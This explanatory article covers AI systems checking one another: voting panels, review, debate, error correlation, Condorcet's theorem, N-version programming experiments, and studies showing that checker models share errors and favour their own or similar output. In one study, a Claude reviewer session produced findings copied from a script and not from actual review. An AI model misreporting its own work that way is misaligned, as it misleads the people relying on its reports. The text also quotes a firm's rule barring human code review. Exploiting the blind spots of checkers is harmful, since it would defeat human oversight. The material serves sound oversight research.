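# Agreement and mutual checking between AI systems that reason alike

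## What agreement between AI systems can and cannot show

In mutual checking between AI systems, one system judges, reviews, questions or argues against the output of another. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce answers, documents and computer code. The system that judges is the checker, and the system whose answer or reasoning it assesses is its counterpart. When a checker confirms an answer, people tend to trust that answer more than they would trust one model alone. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the checker would have noticed if its counterpart had been wrong, which people cannot tell from the agreement alone.

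The practice has spread because AI systems now write more than people can read. The clearest record comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before accepting). The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't reflect defects that nobody has noticed yet.

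Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, assumes that the same imbalance exists in documentation and data analyses. It is less clear whether AI review corrects it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This result could hide some benefit if the most overloaded developers are the quickest to adopt AI review. Some firms have removed people from code review altogether. One of them, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted in Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

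### Five ways for one system to check another

The simplest protocol is to have models vote separately. Several models, called a panel, answer the same question without seeing one another's answers, and someone counts or compares the results. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a version of this called Model Council. It sends one question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ, so that the user can choose between them "with higher confidence".

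In review, the checker starts from a finished answer. Microsoft's Copilot also has a review mode, called Critique, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a more elaborate code reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, verify what they find to weed out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the pull request. By the company's figures, code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool, though more comments do not necessarily mean that more defects were caught.

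Discussion is a protocol in which models read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers often call it multi-agent debate, although the models don't have to take sides. A traveller runs a discussion by hand when she asks three chatbots whether she needs a visa, pastes each answer into the other two windows, and asks all three for a final reply.

In a judged debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a third party decides. A tenant might have one chatbot argue that her lease lets the landlord keep the deposit and another argue that it does not, then make up her own mind. Because the two sides disagree by design, an error they share appears as a flaw in the argument that neither side points out.

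In cross-examination, one system questions another. Suppose a chatbot claims that a composer finished an opera in 1842. A second system asks, in separate questions, how old the composer was then, where he was living, and when the opera was first performed. If the answers are inconsistent, something in the account is wrong, and the second system can detect this without knowing the true date.

An agent's failure to object is poor evidence that it checked the work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures don't show how often agents do act on such evidence.

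### Errors that coincide

Suppose two systems answer the same list of yes/no questions. Their errors are independent if learning that one system got a question wrong doesn't change the chance that the other got it wrong. Independence depends on both the two systems and the list of questions. Two systems can each score 80% on the list whether they miss the same questions or quite different ones.

Error correlation measures the departure from independence. For each system, write a column with a 1 for every question it got wrong and a 0 for every question it got right. The correlation between the two columns is the phi coefficient, φ. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the systems fail on exactly the same questions; below 0, they fail together less often than independent systems would. If each system is wrong with probability q, then

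φ = (P(both wrong) − q²) / (q(1 − q)).

With q = 0.2, this rearranges to

P(both wrong) = 0.04 + 0.16φ,

and the same steps give P(both right) = 0.64 + 0.16φ. On a yes/no question two wrong answers are the same answer, so the systems agree whenever they are both right or both wrong. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

(0.64 + 0.16φ) / (0.68 + 0.32φ).

| φ | Both wrong | The two agree | An agreed answer is right |
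|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 80.8% | 87% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As φ rises, the two systems agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. At φ = 1 they always agree, and the agreed answer is right 80% of the time, the same as the first system's answer alone. At φ = 0.4 the agreed answer is right 87% of the time, but the second system, despite its 80% accuracy, also gets wrong 52% of the questions that the first gets wrong, so it fails to catch more than half of the first system's mistakes. If their errors were independent, it would get 20% of those questions wrong.

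Agreement still has some value as evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at hard science questions answered by models from two companies, and its conclusion that agreement across model families "is itself not evidence of correctness" is too strong if taken literally. For two yes/no checkers of equal accuracy that are right more often than wrong, agreement raises the chance of a right answer at any φ below 1, though the increase may be far smaller than a user expects.

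The calculation changes when a question has more than two options. Suppose there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. If two independent systems are each right 80% of the time, they are right in 98% of the cases where they agree, because they would seldom pick the same wrong answer by chance. In practice, though, wrong options are rarely equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on the set of possible answers and on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general.

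Item difficulty, the chance that a system of a given kind gets a particular item wrong, can make errors coincide even when systems don't reason alike. Suppose two systems never err on the easy half of a test, and each independently has a 40% chance of erring on each question in the hard half. Each is right on 80% of the whole test. Both are wrong on 8% of it, compared with 4% if their errors were independent over the whole test. The correlation between their errors (φ) is therefore 0.25, solely because the same questions are hard for both.

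The 89% in the table describes what agreement is worth on that test, whatever causes the systems to make the same errors. The cause does matter a good deal for judging whether a different checker would do better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists three possible causes: knowledge acquired from similar text, properties of the items, and mistakes in the answer key. If the answer key is wrong, both systems may have been right.

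### Condorcet's theorem and the independence it needs

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem, which gives conditions under which the majority of a group of checkers is more likely to be right than a single checker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two premises for a choice between two alternatives: each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

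With voters who are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of nine 98.0%. Adding two voters can change the result only when the existing voters are split by a single vote. The added voters are then more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong. In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles near 80%, well over half, so the majority is almost certain to be right.

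Voters who do not talk to each other can still fail the independence premise because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their votes can have common causes, such as a shared witness, textbook or stuffy courtroom. Dietrich and List apply this to juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's premise requires that the truth not affect the votes through anything the voters share, but in a trial it does so through a shared body of evidence. If that evidence points to the wrong person, a larger jury is more likely to convict him.

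If we apply the theorem to a single question, with all the shared circumstances held fixed, the votes may well be independent. But some questions are misleading, and on those each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence premise fails. If we instead average the probabilities over all questions, the voters are competent again but no longer independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no reading of the probabilities justifies both premises at once.

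A panel that decides by majority vote can do worse than any one of its members. Suppose three quarters of a test's questions are straightforward and every voter gets them right. The rest are misleading, and each voter has only a 20% chance of getting each one right, independently of the other voters. Each voter then scores 80% on average. A majority of three scores 77.6%, and larger panels score closer to 75%, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. A panel of nine may provide only as much information as a few independent votes.

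A panel of AI models can be less accurate than its best member. In a test of Colombian law reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. Weak members can also pull a majority below its best member, although a majority of 15 independent voters, each only 70% accurate, would be right 95% of the time on yes/no questions.

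### Where similarity between models comes from

Language models share causes of error that human jurors mostly do not. The most direct is identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Copies, or separate runs of the same model, differ only in their input and in the randomness of how they generate text. Asking the same model five times averages out the randomness but does not remove mistakes that the weights reliably produce.

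Different models share causes as well:

- Training text. Developers draw on much the same public web pages, books and code, so a false statement that is common there can end up in many models.
- Training methods. If two developers reward the same kinds of answer, their models may acquire the same habits, such as a preference for a confident tone.
- One another's output. A developer may train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and the older model's mistakes can come along with it.
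- The prompt or the evidence. An ambiguous question, or a misleading document that every checker receives, can lead otherwise unlike systems to one wrong answer.

These causes call for different precautions. A reviewer working in the conversation where another system produced the answer can be influenced by that conversation. A fresh session removes this influence, even with the same model. Switching models does not protect against a misleading document, and Song points out that it does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors either.

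### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat a similar checker as independent. Someone sees two models agree, uses the table's 94% line when the pair belongs on the 87% line or lower, and accepts a wrong answer. The person or program that counts the votes can make this mistake even if each checker worked well.

The opposite mistake is to treat a different checker as similar. A checker has to interpret what its counterpart wrote, and it may project, inferring what the counterpart wants, knows or will do from what it would want, know or do itself instead of from the evidence. Suppose one system reports "old records removed" after tidying a database. A checker that would have saved a backup first may assume that a backup exists and approve the work. Statements of confidence can be misread in the same way, since "probably safe" may mean a 60% chance when one system writes it and a 95% chance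 when another does.

Using a model from another developer as the checker, instead of a copy, may reduce shared errors, but it also makes the checker's own habits a worse guide to what its counterpart meant. A copy may read its counterpart's shorthand correctly and then miss the same error. Many pairs fall somewhere between, because two models can be alike in some ways and different in others. They may have learned the same false date from the same web pages and still mean quite different odds by "probably".

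## Software written or reviewed by separate parties

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The versions run on the same input, and a small voting program accepts the majority's output. If the input triggers a bug in one of three versions, the other two outvote it.

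The hope is that two separately written programs will rarely fail on the same input. If each fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps on separate processors and disconnected the system when their outputs diverged. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the outputs differed. Some advocates also wanted to test software by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and counting every output on which they agreed as correct, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers.

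### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Multi-version programming rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program, part of a hypothetical missile defence system, read radar reflections, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but were not allowed to consult each other.

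Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same bugs from every version. The 27 versions then ran on a million random inputs. For every input, Knight and Leveson compared each version's 241 output values with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

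The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson built a null model from the versions' own failure rates. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails is

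P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one version fails, and the chance of a joint failure is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure rates, this is about 127 inputs in a million. Failures therefore coincided about ten times as often as independence predicts. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected count, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

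Contact between the students probably does not explain the shared faults, because each one appeared in versions from both universities. One was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. The points are in line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

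A shared fault does not always make programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but two or more of them failed together on only eight inputs. Programs can also fail together because of faults that have nothing visible in common, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in the 27 versions to explain how this happens.

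Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while at least two members of a group of three failed together on about 40. Three versions were thus nearly 20 times as reliable as one. If they had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about 1 in a million, making them more than 600 times as reliable as one.

### The dispute

The experiment angered some proponents of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

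The main criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment was that classroom programming is not N-version programming, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA papers had counted faults but had not tested whether the versions failed independently. They also noted that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. This left the programmers little room to differ, and checking similar designs against each other can easily miss an error they all contain.

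Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a vote produces a wrong output only if the majority make *similar* errors, so versions that fail in different ways should not count. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no output when it needs one. The appropriate definition depends on what happens after a disagreement. A railway can turn its signals red and wait, but an aircraft on its final approach has fewer options. Someone who asks two chatbots a question is much better off with two different wrong answers than two identical ones, because the disagreement at least gives them a reason to check.

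The best evidence against the charge of sloppiness came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions of one program. David Eckhardt led the group, which included Kelly, one of the critics. The group reported its results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, it used a development method close to UCLA's and again found that failures were not independent. The average version failed on 0.6% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.02%.

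Neither side had run a controlled comparison of disciplined and casual programming, so it remained possible that discipline reduces joint failures. Knight and Leveson's programs were small, at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this program, and that reliability figures that assume independence may be too optimistic.

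Whether versions of a program fail independently matters most where the required reliability is extreme. Regulators expect critical systems in airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this directly would take roughly a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years on one machine. Measuring modest failure rates for two versions would take less time, but multiplying those rates to estimate how often both fail together is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low rates either.

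### Why strangers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why programmers who never communicate should not be expected to write programs that fail independently. They treated each program as a random draw from the population of all programs that teams might write from a specification. The share of this population that fails on input x, written p(x), is low for a routine input and high for one that depends on an awkward case. It is the item difficulty of the previous section, with programs in place of models.

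For a fixed input x, two separately drawn versions both fail with probability p(x)², because the draws are independent. Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the chance of a joint failure is E[p²]. A single version fails with probability E[p], so independence over the whole range of inputs would give (E[p])². The two are related by

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

Since a variance is never negative, joint failures are at least as common as they would be if failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if all inputs are equally hard.

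Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with p = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with p = 0.5. One version then fails on 5.9% of inputs:

E[p] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

Independence would put the rate of joint failure at 0.059², or 0.35%. The actual rate is

E[p²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251,

or 2.5%, about seven times as high. Learning that one version has failed raises the chance that the input was a hard one from 10% to 85%, and on hard inputs another version fails half the time.

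Voting helps little here. A majority of three fails on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 5.9% for one version, but would fail on only 1.0% if failures were independent. More versions don't help, because each has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input. Knight and Leveson's versions gained far more from voting, so difficulty must have been less uneven across inputs in their experiment, but they suspected the same mechanism. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The model also applies to observers, who can all misread the same ambiguous move in a card game.

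Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, asked what happens when the two versions come from deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, p_A(x) and p_B(x), and the chance of a joint failure becomes

E[p_A p_B] = E[p_A] E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair fails together less often than independent versions would. Suppose a different 10% of inputs is hard for each method, with the same probabilities as before. Each version still fails on 5.9% of inputs, but the two fail together on only 0.11%, less than a third of the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent.

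The benefit of using a different method depends on what it replaces. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair can't exceed the average of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions, because (p_A − p_B)² is never negative. But it can exceed the rate for a pair from the better method. If B is worse than A on every input, two A versions are the better choice, however different B's approach is.

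### Code and tests from one reading

Writing every program several times was too expensive for most projects. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with them. Each run of a model draws a program from the range that its weights and prompt allow, much like a draw from Eckhardt and Lee's imaginary population. Programs from several copies of one model therefore resemble versions produced by one method, while programs from two different models resemble versions produced by Littlewood and Miller's two methods.

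Most AI-written code has only one version, which is checked with tests, and often the same agent writes both. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, explain why this can go wrong even when the agent takes no shortcuts. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders "over 50 euros", and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly 50. It writes code that ships a 50-euro order free, then a test to confirm that it does. The test passes despite the mistake. A hundred more tests based on the same reading would also miss it, because the code and the tests share the same misreading.

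Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't repeat the first agent's misreading of the specification. It may pick up the misreading from the first agent's code or notes. Even if it sees only the specification, another copy of the model might misread the same sentence in the same way.

Sion and April compared test writers on three small web services, with 46 seeded faults. A seeded fault is a deliberate edit that breaks a correct program in one place and that a basic set of tests doesn't catch. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service along with its own tests. Then a verifier in a fresh session wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. The verifier was either Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

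Over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of the seeded faults, and a fresh Sonnet session's tests caught 95.4%. The fresh session did better on 11 faults and worse on one. Most of the difference came from interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, a key that prevents a retried payment from being charged twice has to belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder's tests never caught the faults that tied such a key to the login session, while the fresh Sonnet session's tests caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

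The study found incomplete testing but no cases of code and tests sharing a misreading, because the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs. The builder had no comparable budget for a further round of tests, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the fresh session rather than from extra work.

GPT-5.5's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. They did worse than the fresh Sonnet session's tests on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison included only one outside model, so this could mean that GPT-5.5 was worse at writing tests for this job, rather than that a different developer's model has nothing to add.

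Separately written tests can reject correct behaviour. Fewer than 1% of the fresh Sonnet session's tests did so, mostly because they required something that the specification leaves open. But a single bad test is enough to hold up a release, and such tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. The software that runs the tests can also make valid tests fail. Sion and April's software at first called every test without its inputs, which caused many such failures. The builder pointed out the mistake when it rejected the resulting complaints.

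### One specification in two formal languages

Another approach keeps the same model but changes the language it writes in. A formal specification states in logic which outputs a program may give for each input. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, can then check code against the specification or check whether two specifications mean the same thing. But if a model translates the user's request into logic, that translation may also be wrong.

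*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which voting picks the wrong translation of a task into a specification. The task is to return the largest position in a list whose value is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, a model produced a correct specification five times and the same wrong one eight times. The wrong one allows −1 even when such a position exists. Plurality voting accepts the most common meaning, so it selects the wrong specification.

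One proposed remedy is to have the model express the task in two artificial languages built for that task. The model first writes ten drafts in ordinary logical notation. A program cuts these drafts into fragments and turns each fragment into a word of a new language. It does this twice, cutting in different places, so that word-for-word substitution cannot translate a draft from one language into the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

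In earlier work on N-version programming, Kelly and Avizienis used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three specifications, and Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence "syntactic only". The same concern applies when one model writes in two languages, since it may carry a misunderstanding from one to the other.

Dai and colleagues measured how often it did. They took pairs of wrong specifications and counted how many had the same wrong meaning, averaging over three model settings:

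| Task collection | Both in ordinary notation | One in each new language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder problems) | 10.07% | 5.72% |

The new languages cut coinciding errors by 43% on LiveCodeBench but by only 13% on HumanEval+, where more than a fifth of the wrong pairs still agreed. One reason is that both languages come from the same drafts. When the method accepted an incorrect specification, usually none of the drafts was correct.

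The share of accepted specifications that were correct was also higher than with the strongest alternative, by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. The method achieved this partly by accepting specifications for far fewer tasks, 30% on HumanEval+ and 9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 73% and 49% for plurality voting. Accepting so few seems justified, because the drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks.

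Disagreement was informative in at least one case. A task asked whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word, but didn't say what to do if the word to search for is empty. For that case, eight of the model's ten specifications in one language made the answer no, and all ten in the other made it yes. The model looked sure of its answer within each language, but comparing the two showed that the user had to decide.

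### A fresh session or a different model

A user who wants a model's output checked can ask in the same conversation, start a new one, or use a different model. Song compared these options on 30 artifacts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The errors included false facts, internal contradictions and missing functions.

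Song tested ten ways of reviewing, using each one three times on every artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. Software compared each reviewer's findings with the planted errors by location and keywords. The score is F1, which combines the share of findings that match a planted error with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

| Reviewer | What it had in front of it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
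| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Artifact only | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Request and artifact | 23.8% |
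| Claude, same session, asked to look again | Conversation and first review | 21.7% |

Only the score for asking Claude to look again differs significantly from that of a fresh Claude session given just the artifact. The experiment gives little support to the idea that a fresh session by itself makes a better reviewer, and no clear sign that one review by a different model is better than one by the same model.

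A second review can find errors that the first missed. In the first round, a fresh Claude session matched 56 of 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together matched 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

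However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts for which every session had succeeded. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, a mixed pair can beat two reviews by the weaker reviewer without beating two by the stronger one.

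The two models' misses were also correlated, with φ at about 0.31. If the models had kept their individual success rates but missed errors independently, they would together have matched about 96 errors instead of 85. Some of the correlation may reflect planted errors that are hard for any reviewer to notice. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the combined share of errors matched only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

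The models seemed to have different strengths. On code, a fresh Claude session had the highest F1, at 40.7%. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions. Song did not test these differences for significance, but a pattern like this would make a mixed pair worthwhile. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms reflected gaps in their own knowledge. In most of those, the reviewer said that some tool or feature of Claude's did not exist.

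The results need confirmation. The paper has a single author and has not been formally peer reviewed. The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw output, because the session that ran them copied the findings into files. Song discarded one run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and calls the remaining Claude records unverified. Results also varied widely between runs. Fresh Claude sessions matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% comes from the upper end of the possible pairings. The software may also have given Claude too little credit, because it searched for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first round were in English.

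Song's mixed pair benefited from an outside model, whereas Sion and April's outside verifier did worse than a fresh session of the builder's model. The two results are compatible, since GPT-5.4 scored at least as well as Claude in the first study and GPT-5.5 scored below Sonnet in the second. Each study either used work written by a single model or checked the work against a single outside test writer, so neither can separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of the reviewer's skill. Separating them would require an experiment in which several models each write some of the artifacts and review all of them. This would also show whether a model is more lenient towards its own work.

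## How often different language models make the same mistake

Song's estimate of 0.31 for φ came from two models and 150 planted errors. Public leaderboards allow a far larger comparison because they record many models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered openly available models and provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's Helm, also covers proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each.

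For every pair of models, researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on the Helm questions, compared with 12.7% and 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. Comparing two models' answers would therefore have revealed a disagreement on only 40% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, on average.

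A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared mistakes.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, but the firms were clearly not judging them independently.

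### Developer, design and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most on their errors. The regression estimates how agreement changes with one feature of a pair while the others stay the same. The table gives these changes in percentage points, calculated from their coefficients. Base architecture means the underlying model design, which other developers often adapt.

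| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both one standard deviation less accurate than average | −0.4 | −8.3 |

On Helm, two accurate models from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. Accuracy affected this agreement much more there than having the same developer did. This makes it harder to choose a checker, since the obvious choice is the best model from another company.

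The effect of accuracy depends partly on the measure. Kim and colleagues also took all the questions that *at least one* model in a pair got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. By this measure, accuracy alone no longer mattered on the Hugging Face questions, although models of similar accuracy still agreed more. On Helm, pairs of accurate models still agreed more than other pairs.

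One way to compare two models is to take the questions that at least one gets wrong and calculate the share that both get wrong. This measure makes accurate models look less alike than they are. If two independent models each get 40% of all questions wrong, the share is 25%. If each gets only 10% wrong, the share falls to about 5%, although the models are still independent. A fair comparison has to allow for how often both models would be wrong by chance, given their accuracy.

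### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed such a measure, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A model usually spreads its probability over several options. The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

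p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …

CAPA averages this over all questions. For the chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. If every question has k options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong, assuming all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than chance.

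Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always put all their probability on one option, and get 80 right each. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. Suppose also that both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. CAPA then depends on how many of those 10 wrong answers are the same:

| Same wrong answer | Observed agreement | φ | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
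| 0 of 10 | 70% | 0.375 | 0.13 |
| 6 of 10 | 76% | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 10 of 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.42 |

φ is the same in every row because it records only whether an answer was right or wrong. CAPA also reflects which wrong answer each model gave. Using probabilities matters when models are undecided. If one model puts 51% on yes and the other 51% on no, their top choices disagree completely, but CAPA treats them as agreeing about half the time.

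Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA, so their errors were more alike than their accuracy alone would explain. The trend was stronger among models with further training to follow instructions. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both drew on the same leaderboard.

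### Why a checker accepts a wrong answer

A model checking another model's answer may accept a mistake because it makes the same one. To isolate this cause, Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for all the other models. The checker never read the other models' responses, so their style could not affect the scores. The scores still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the checker, especially those from the same company, because shared errors counted as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

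A checker may also prefer text like its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. Some leaderboards that use a model to score answers therefore leave that model out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether checkers also favour models that resemble them, in which case leaving out only the checker would not be enough. A checker could also favour another AI system for reasons unrelated to the answer or its style, for example because the checker's training rewarded generous feedback.

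Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine checkers from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The checkers then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

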